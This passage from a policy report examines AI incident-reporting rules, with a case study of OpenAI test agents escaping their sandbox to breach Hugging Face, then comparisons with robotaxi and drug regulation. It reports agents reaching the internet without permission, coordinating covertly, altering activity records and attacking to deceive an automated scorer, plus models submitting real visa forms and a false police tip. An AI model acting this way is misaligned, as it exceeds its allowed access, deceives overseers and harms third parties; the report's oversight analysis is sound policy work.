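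It is too early to say that SB 53 has failed to produce evidence for future policy, but an incident could take two years to lead to a new rule. If a developer discovers an incident on 2 January 2027, it must report it by 17 January. The incident would first appear in the public summary due on 1 January 2028. A bill based on that summary might pass that autumn and take effect in January 2029. Officials can speed this up by sending individual reports to the legislature, though they must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security.

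New York's annual summary must include any changes the office recommends to the law. California requires an annual review of what counts as a frontier model or developer, but not of what counts as a critical safety incident. If an event shows that this definition is too narrow, no agency has a specific duty to propose a better one.

### Under-reporting, safe harbours and secrecy

The fear of lawsuits that discourages companies from testing for dangers can also stop them from reporting failures. If a report would expose a developer to $50 million in damages, a $1 million fine for failing to report would be a weak deterrent, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's larger fines give companies more reason to report, provided regulators can detect unreported incidents.

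IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. These could make companies more candid, but a broad safe harbour would weaken their incentive to be careful. Aviation's narrower approach seems better. The FAA waives penalties for an honest mistake, but not for an accident or a crime. An AI law could offer similarly narrow protection if it barred plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts by other means.

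Keeping reports secret involves a similar trade-off. Reports may describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and companies may disclose more if competitors can't read their reports. But other developers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. ASRS deals with this by publishing reports without names, which works because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of AI models exceeded the states' computing threshold in 2026. With so few developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful might also reveal which company it was about.

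Developers can instead share information privately with each other. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement in detail. Even if the agreement works well, it gives regulators no evidence for rules unless the companies choose to pass the information on.

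### Near misses, smaller models and agents

The attack on Hugging Face and several similar events in 2026 became public through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies they had breached and government evaluators. To the governance research organisation GovAI, this suggests important gaps in the reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

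1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to that agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

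Requiring reports of near misses would probably do most to give regulators evidence before a disaster, but only if the law defined near misses narrowly enough for officials to examine each one. Independent investigators would also need the data that developers preserve, just as the NTSB needs flight recorders. Kara's recommendations therefore depend on one another, and a state that adopted only the first might receive many more short statements without learning why the failures happened.

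All seven are mainly about frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should look beyond these companies. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it can do. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone could download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also want reporting duties to extend to businesses that deploy open-weight models, because the developers of those models cannot easily see what happens after release.

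California left out smaller developers to avoid burdening companies that are not at the frontier, and it encourages, but does not require, reports about less powerful models. The concern about burden is reasonable, because hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026, and a duty to report every malfunction would cost small businesses a great deal and produce mostly trivial reports.

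A mixed system could limit the burden of reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. Large developers and businesses in high-risk fields could be required to report serious harm and a short list of dangerous near misses, while everyone else reported voluntarily and in confidence. The hospital engineer could then describe what the agent did without proving that the incident met a legal definition, and an official who received the same account from three hospitals would have a reason to question the developer.

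## How did reporting rules work when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of these reporting rules. Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

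No American AI law required OpenAI to report the incident. The public found out because Hugging Face announced the break-in and OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible.

### Fifty-six days from the first signs to the admission

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents in training found ways to reach the internet without permission and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders linked it to a test of hacking skills, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

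| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices at about this time | −46 |
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert and lets the test continue | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI responds to a compromised internal service | −6 |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends | 2 |
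| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version from the same model family | 18 |
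| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion within about two days. OpenAI took much longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents were still gaining access. The two companies did not compare the stolen credentials until 20 July, when they saw that they were probably investigating the same incident.

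Attributing the intrusion therefore took nine days from its start, or four from Hugging Face's announcement. On the day it made the connection, OpenAI decided on a remedy and began to act by stopping the tests, but it took another nine days to find and shut down the last related version of the model. No public authority made any of these decisions. The remedy came too late to help Hugging Face, which had been free of the agents for a week.

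OpenAI took nine days to stop the tests after the intrusion, or 55 days counting from late May. The longer figure is more useful because it includes the weeks in which OpenAI could still have prevented the attack. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

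### Would a legal deadline have helped?

On 20 July, OpenAI learned of its role in the attack, and it disclosed the attack publicly the next day. If the existing reporting laws had covered the attack and their deadlines had run from 20 July, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 23 July, the five-day deadline in the EU's code of practice on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner.

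A duty to report near misses could have made more difference. If the deadline had run from the 27 June alert, officials would have received a report by 30 June under a 72-hour rule or by 2 July under a five-day rule, both more than a week before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

Even a prompt report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's responders thought the test could continue, and the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know the significance of the agents' communication with each other. Officials would probably have received a short note about a problem the company considered under control. To stop the attack, they would have needed to ask harder questions than OpenAI's staff had asked, within days.

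### California, Brussels and Washington respond

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The attack had caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

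That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Outside investigators later found that agents had altered records of their own activity, so the law's provision on deceptive models arguably applied. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the state's reading is reasonable.

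California has another source of information about unreleased models. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries cover risks the developer has assessed, so they might not reveal an incident it failed to foresee or notice. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack.

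OpenAI notified the European Union, according to GovAI, but it is unclear whether it had to. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the duty to report to market access. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product by the time of the August report, so the duty may have applied to its smaller part in the attack. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to fine such developers began in August.

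Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require large developers to report safety incidents, and it would give the government power to shut models down. Its penalties would run to $20 million a day, far above California's. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a different proposal from six House members, under which auditors accredited by the Commerce Department would check the security of the most powerful models.

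The White House's voluntary testing framework, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### Incidents that came to light later

Within days of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other evaluations.

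Another OpenAI incident became public only because outsiders found it. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company then filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the AI Act forbids undue delay in reporting.

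In late September, Anthropic found incidents in which models under test had used real government services. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The department received one application in May and 19 in August. It processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In July, another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

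Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on 8 October, more than four months after the first one. The Philadelphia police also learned of the false tip in early October and criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. In both cases, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that part.

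These disclosures cannot show how common such incidents are. Companies disclosed more incidents after July partly because they had started looking for them, and a developer that has disclosed none may have had none or may not have searched its records.

### What was binding by December

Anthropic's October disclosure led to a much firmer demand from the federal government. On 9 October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, and called this process "not optional". But as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Its statement cited a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers, apparently the accord that six companies had signed on 29 September. Hiscott and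 Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe that accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reports. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the meeting started a 120-day period for the task force's work, ending around 12 February 2027.

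On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Misbehavior caused by an outsider manipulating the agent is not primarily a control incident. The practices also cover near misses. The agencies call on developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system.

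| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover an attack like this one? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No, according to the state |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August | Unclear where the model is unreleased |
| New York and Illinois laws | Reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Probably not, if officials follow California's reading |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Probably |
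| White House demand of 9 October | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty | Yes |
| Federal practices of 16 October | Voluntary | Yes |

The measures that clearly cover an attack like this one therefore have no stated penalties, and the state laws with penalties probably do not cover it. A company that ignored the White House might still suffer, since the government buys AI and can pressure developers in other ways. In June, for example, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. But this pressure is unpredictable, and engineers cannot work out from it which events to report.

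The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This might encourage companies to be candid, but its value depends on whether the protection covers only the reporting or also the underlying failure.

### What the outside investigators did not examine

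OpenAI invited two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Their 91-page report of 26 August drew on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

The explanation for the attack also changed. In July OpenAI said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's August account partly matches this finding. If California had required a report by 4 August, it would probably have contained the earlier explanation, which is a good reason to require a proper investigation after the first notice.

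The inquiry was narrow, and accounts differ on the dates it covered. Mission Local reports that it covered 26 June to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports 7 to 13 July, the period on which METR says the records focused. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated the incident and fixed the problems.

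So nobody independent has published an explanation of why OpenAI did not act on what it knew in May and June. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, but CrowdStrike was one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes, and Bonta's investigation may go further.

### Did the system work?

People who prefer to regulate on evidence can point to a good outcome. The harm was small, the victim stopped the attack, and both companies disclosed it publicly before any legal deadline would have expired. OpenAI then paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Society learned something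 important about AI agents with little harm, in line with what Gans's economic model of learning by doing implies is desirable.

However, the harm was limited in large part because Hugging Face had a capable security team and the agents were looking for information about a test. A hospital with weaker defences might not have noticed them for weeks. OpenAI had also failed to learn enough from less harmful incidents in May and June to prevent the attack.

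A second view is that the system failed because disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had already told the public and the police. No victim had spoken up about the German wiki incident, and OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about it for weeks. Two cases prove little, and the wiki incident was less serious, but the contrast is consistent with companies disclosing mainly when someone else is about to.

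Hugging Face and OpenAI both now want binding rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise confidential information. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the visa forms or the false police tip, because neither involved bypassing anyone's security.

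The main weakness in July was that OpenAI did not notice what its own agents were doing, and compulsory disclosure would not have fixed that. Disclosure rules could help indirectly if companies had to monitor their tests to comply, and OpenAI's proposal includes a duty to monitor.

### An ordinary control failure

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) sees the attack mainly as the failure of an ordinary company that disabled safeguards, set up its test environment badly and exposed a third party to harm. Klonick argues that OpenAI described its mistake in a way that advertised its product, as if the models were too capable to contain. On this view, a kill switch solves the wrong problem, and Congress should instead require incident reports, independent audits of how developers contain and test models, security standards for internal testing, and liability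 for harm to third parties.

Klonick also worries that a bad rule would be hard to replace, as with website cookie notices, which persist although they achieve little. This is again the problem of irreversible regulation, and a reason to diagnose the failure correctly before legislating.

Klonick wrote this on 29 July, and much of what came out later supports it. Staff let a suspicious test continue, and OpenAI was not running monitoring that it already used elsewhere. But Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" understates what the agents did. Hundreds of agents worked together, and agents found several software flaws that nobody had known about. A company could take the precautions that were normal in early 2026 and still lose control of agents like these, so auditors would need standards that get stricter as models become more capable.

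The timeline mostly supports Klonick's doubts about a kill switch too. The government could not have ordered a shutdown in time, because the intrusion ended a week before anyone knew which company's models were responsible. The bill's requirement that developers build the technical means to shut models down looks more useful, because OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every related version.

Of Klonick's remedies, an audit before July would probably have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because an auditor could have asked why the most dangerous tests ran without the usual monitoring. Liability is less certain to have any effect, because Hugging Face would have to sue a company that Delangue had publicly thanked for its help and that had since given Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence.

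## How far can existing sector regulators handle AI?

No regulator supervised the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but many other uses of AI are already regulated. A hospital that uses AI to read scans answers to a medical regulator, and a bank that uses it to approve loans answers to a bank supervisor. Under sector-based regulation, regulators like these govern AI in their own fields, instead of a single agency governing it everywhere. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulators should mainly watch how people use AI.

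An agency that has studied road crashes for decades knows what harm to look for, whether a person or a computer is driving. It can usually act under existing law. It can also fit its rules to the setting, which matters because an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations would be intolerable in a braking system.

Automated driving is a good test of this approach because driverless cars have carried the public for years and regulators have already taken some off the road.

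### The American crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Existing law already let the agency demand reports about vehicle equipment, and NHTSA counts driving software as equipment, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. Before the order, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the agency's sources of timely crash reports were limited and varied between manufacturers.

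The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), binds named vehicle makers, equipment makers and fleet operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver keeps watch. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting because the software handed back control just before impact.

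| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

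The time limit starts when the company hears of the crash, even if from a news story it has not verified. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of each report, though companies may ask it to withhold the written narrative and two other items. California's SB 53 is much weaker on penalties and publication.

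Before the 2025 amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update on the tenth day. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the new version as a significant easing of some duties, although there had been speculation that the government would repeal the order. NHTSA's chief counsel said the change would help companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The order is an example of adaptive regulation, since NHTSA has amended it three times and the reporting duty lapses in April 2028 unless the agency extends it.

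The longer deadline may matter little in the worst cases. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. But a company that wants to hide information about a crash now has four more days before it must file a written report.

### Cruise leaves out the dragging

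On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event the next day. But its written report that day and its update on 11 October did not mention the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The company first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. Although the agency had the video, an official or researcher who relied on the earlier written reports would have thought the car simply stopped. A similar omission would be harder to catch in the short statements that SB 53 requires.

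California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted first. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, citing unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver. On 26 October Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, and on 7 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). By then it had a software update that would have kept the car still.

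The penalties took much longer. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A state commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The total, about $2.1 million, is small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more.

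A more precautionary regulator might not have prevented the crash. San Francisco had asked the state's utilities commission, which shared authority over robotaxis with the DMV, to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded in the city, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A slower expansion would have exposed fewer people to risk. But safety tests might well have missed this fault, since even after Cruise knew what to look for, it needed about three weeks of simulations and driving data to work out when the fault could recur.

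### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how quickly a company can change a whole fleet. A software release installed on most of its cars in mid-September 2025 made some of them stop for a school bus and then drive on while its stop arm was still out. The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By then Waymo's engineers were also looking into a rise in such events. The company decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and had installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. It filed the recall in December (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

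None of these events was a crash, so the reporting order did not cover them. Regulators relied on journalists and schools for information. The Austin school district documented 19 cases. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited these cases when she asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up times and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 update had failed, because most of the violations came after it, according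 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The 56 days therefore cover only the time Waymo took to install a fix, and the full response lag was longer.

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. By 29 June the company had updated every driverless vehicle, 79 days after the first event listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 5 November three more cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show it had fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and issued another recall.

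Waymo said nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events, so the DMV's trigger was a repeated near miss.

### Why waiting works better for cars

A crash leaves a damaged vehicle and usually a witness. People outside the company saw the school-bus violations too, and the buses had cameras.

Regulators can also measure failures per mile driven. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Police issued 12 citations linked to the school-bus fault over roughly seven weeks, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. This rate understates the fault, because not every violation led to a citation, but regulators can still compare it with the rate for human drivers to estimate marginal risk. NHTSA does not collect total mileage under its crash-reporting order, but it did under its settlement with Cruise, by zip code.

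The harm from one failure is also limited, and the company can withdraw the product. Waymo owns every car it recalled, so it had no customers to contact. On 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A robotaxi fleet is therefore close to the best case in the earlier worked example, in which withdrawal always works. But a faulty fleet-wide update reaches every car, as the September 2025 release did.

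### What changes with a general-purpose model

Suppose that agents at a bank and a power company run on the same model as the hospital agent that switched off a security monitor, and they do the same. Three regulators might each hear of one odd event, and none would know that the model was the common cause. If the medical regulator worked this out, it could probably tell the hospital to stop using the agent, but it might have no power to make the developer fix the model or to warn the bank. NHTSA doesn't have this problem with robotaxis, because it has authority over the company that makes the driving system.

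Many harms from general-purpose models are also harder to see and count than crashes, and some uses, such as companionship, have no obvious regulator.

The largest gap is in overseeing the unreleased models that developers use internally to write code, run experiments and test other models. A medical or financial regulator would have had no reason to watch the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since no hospital or bank was using it.

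One way to narrow this gap is to borrow from road safety law. NHTSA's order covers prototypes as soon as they drive on public roads, whether or not the car is for sale, because other people are then exposed to them. An AI law could apply to an unreleased model once it can act on outside computer systems. This would be harder to enforce, because a car company knows when its prototype leaves the test track, but an AI developer may not know when its model gains outside access. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet without permission.

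### Britain relies on its regulators

The United Kingdom has tried the sector-based approach on a national scale. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It did not put them into law. In 2024, a new government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in late 2026 Britain still had no general AI law.

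Regulators' powers vary widely. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would deal with a discriminatory hiring system, can investigate and take legal action but cannot impose fines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out in 2023 that some fields, including recruitment, had no dedicated regulator.

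Regulators were also short of money for staff and expertise. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million for them to share as they prepared for AI. Three months later a House of Commons committee called this clearly insufficient. That evidence is more than two years old and is a poor guide to how well each regulator copes now, but a regulator without technical staff would struggle to question a developer's account of its own model.

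Britain has passed a new law specifically for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Britain has no equivalent statute for developers of frontier AI models. The government's AI Security Institute tests these developers' models, but it depends on their cooperation and has no legal power to block a release.

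### Would a coordinating body be enough?

Supporters of sector regulation can reply that these gaps call for coordination, and that a general AI regulator would be a mistake. A single agency would have to learn medicine, finance and transport from scratch, and its rules might duplicate or contradict those of existing regulators. A small central body could instead collect incident reports from these regulators, lend them technical staff and decide which should lead when a case crosses sectors. Britain already has part of this arrangement in its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for communications, competition, data protection and finance.

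This would work well for the hospital, the bank and the power company. A central body that received all three reports could see that the agents shared a model and alert every regulator whose companies used it. It would also cost much less than giving each regulator its own team of AI specialists.

Coordination would have done much less about the Hugging Face attack. It lets regulators combine the powers they have, but in May and June none of them had clear authority to inspect OpenAI's tests or demand its records. Someone would need legal authority to do so, and enough expertise to question the answers. The law could cover only frontier developers' training, testing and internal use, leaving hospitals, banks and cars to their present regulators. The central body would then regulate a handful of companies, which is more than most supporters of coordination ask for but far less than regulating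 all AI.

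## What does conditional drug approval show about approving first and testing later?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand a company's evidence, question it, and keep the product off the market until the answers are good enough. No regulator clearly had that power over OpenAI's tests. Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve some drugs early and collect part of the proof afterwards. Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real. If it isn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

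With a cancer drug, the surrogate is often how much tumours shrink, and the hoped-for benefit is a longer life. Shrinkage shows up within months, but it can take years to learn whether patients live longer.

Accelerated approval combines precaution with evidence-triggered regulation. Nobody may sell the drug without permission, and the FDA still expects evidence of safety first. The FDA postpones only the proof that the drug's measured effect benefits patients. An AI company that released an untested model and promised to watch for problems would be meeting a much looser standard.

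### Early access since the AIDS crisis

Congress had required strict clinical trials since 1962, and in the 1980s people with AIDS were dying while the trials ran. Activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) describe accelerated approval as a response to that crisis and credit it with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a leukaemia drug. It was later used mainly for cancer drugs.

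*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimates that the roughly 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who took the drugs during the early-access period gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

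About 45% of the patients took a drug that lengthened life, while 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 for each year of life gained. Some of the other patients may have benefited in ways that survival figures don't measure, but many had side effects with little or no benefit. Requiring full proof before approval would have spared them, but it would also have delayed the three drugs that produced most of the benefit.

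### How often did the proof arrive?

*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a 2024 *JAMA* study by Ian Liu and colleagues of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% had left the market for the approved use, and the remaining 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

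Twenty drugs had shown a benefit and 29 had regular approval, so at least nine received regular approval without having shown that they improve survival or quality of life. This was possible because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that 60% of conversions relied on surrogates. Some surrogates are good enough for this, such as LDL cholesterol, where lower levels reliably predict fewer heart attacks. But the link between tumour measurements and survival is often weak.

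Many confirmatory trials also ran late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined all 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had missed an original deadline, four by between five and nearly twelve years. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

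The share of overdue trials, about a third, understates the problem because it leaves out trials that companies finished late. In a study reported by HCPLive, 54 of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late.

### Makena stays on sale for twelve years

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it because, in a trial of about 400 women, fewer of those who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. This measure was a stand-in for the intended benefit, fewer deaths and illnesses among newborns, which the trial was too small to test.

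| Date | Event | Time since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval | 0 |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial finds no benefit | About 8 years |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 9 years 8 months |
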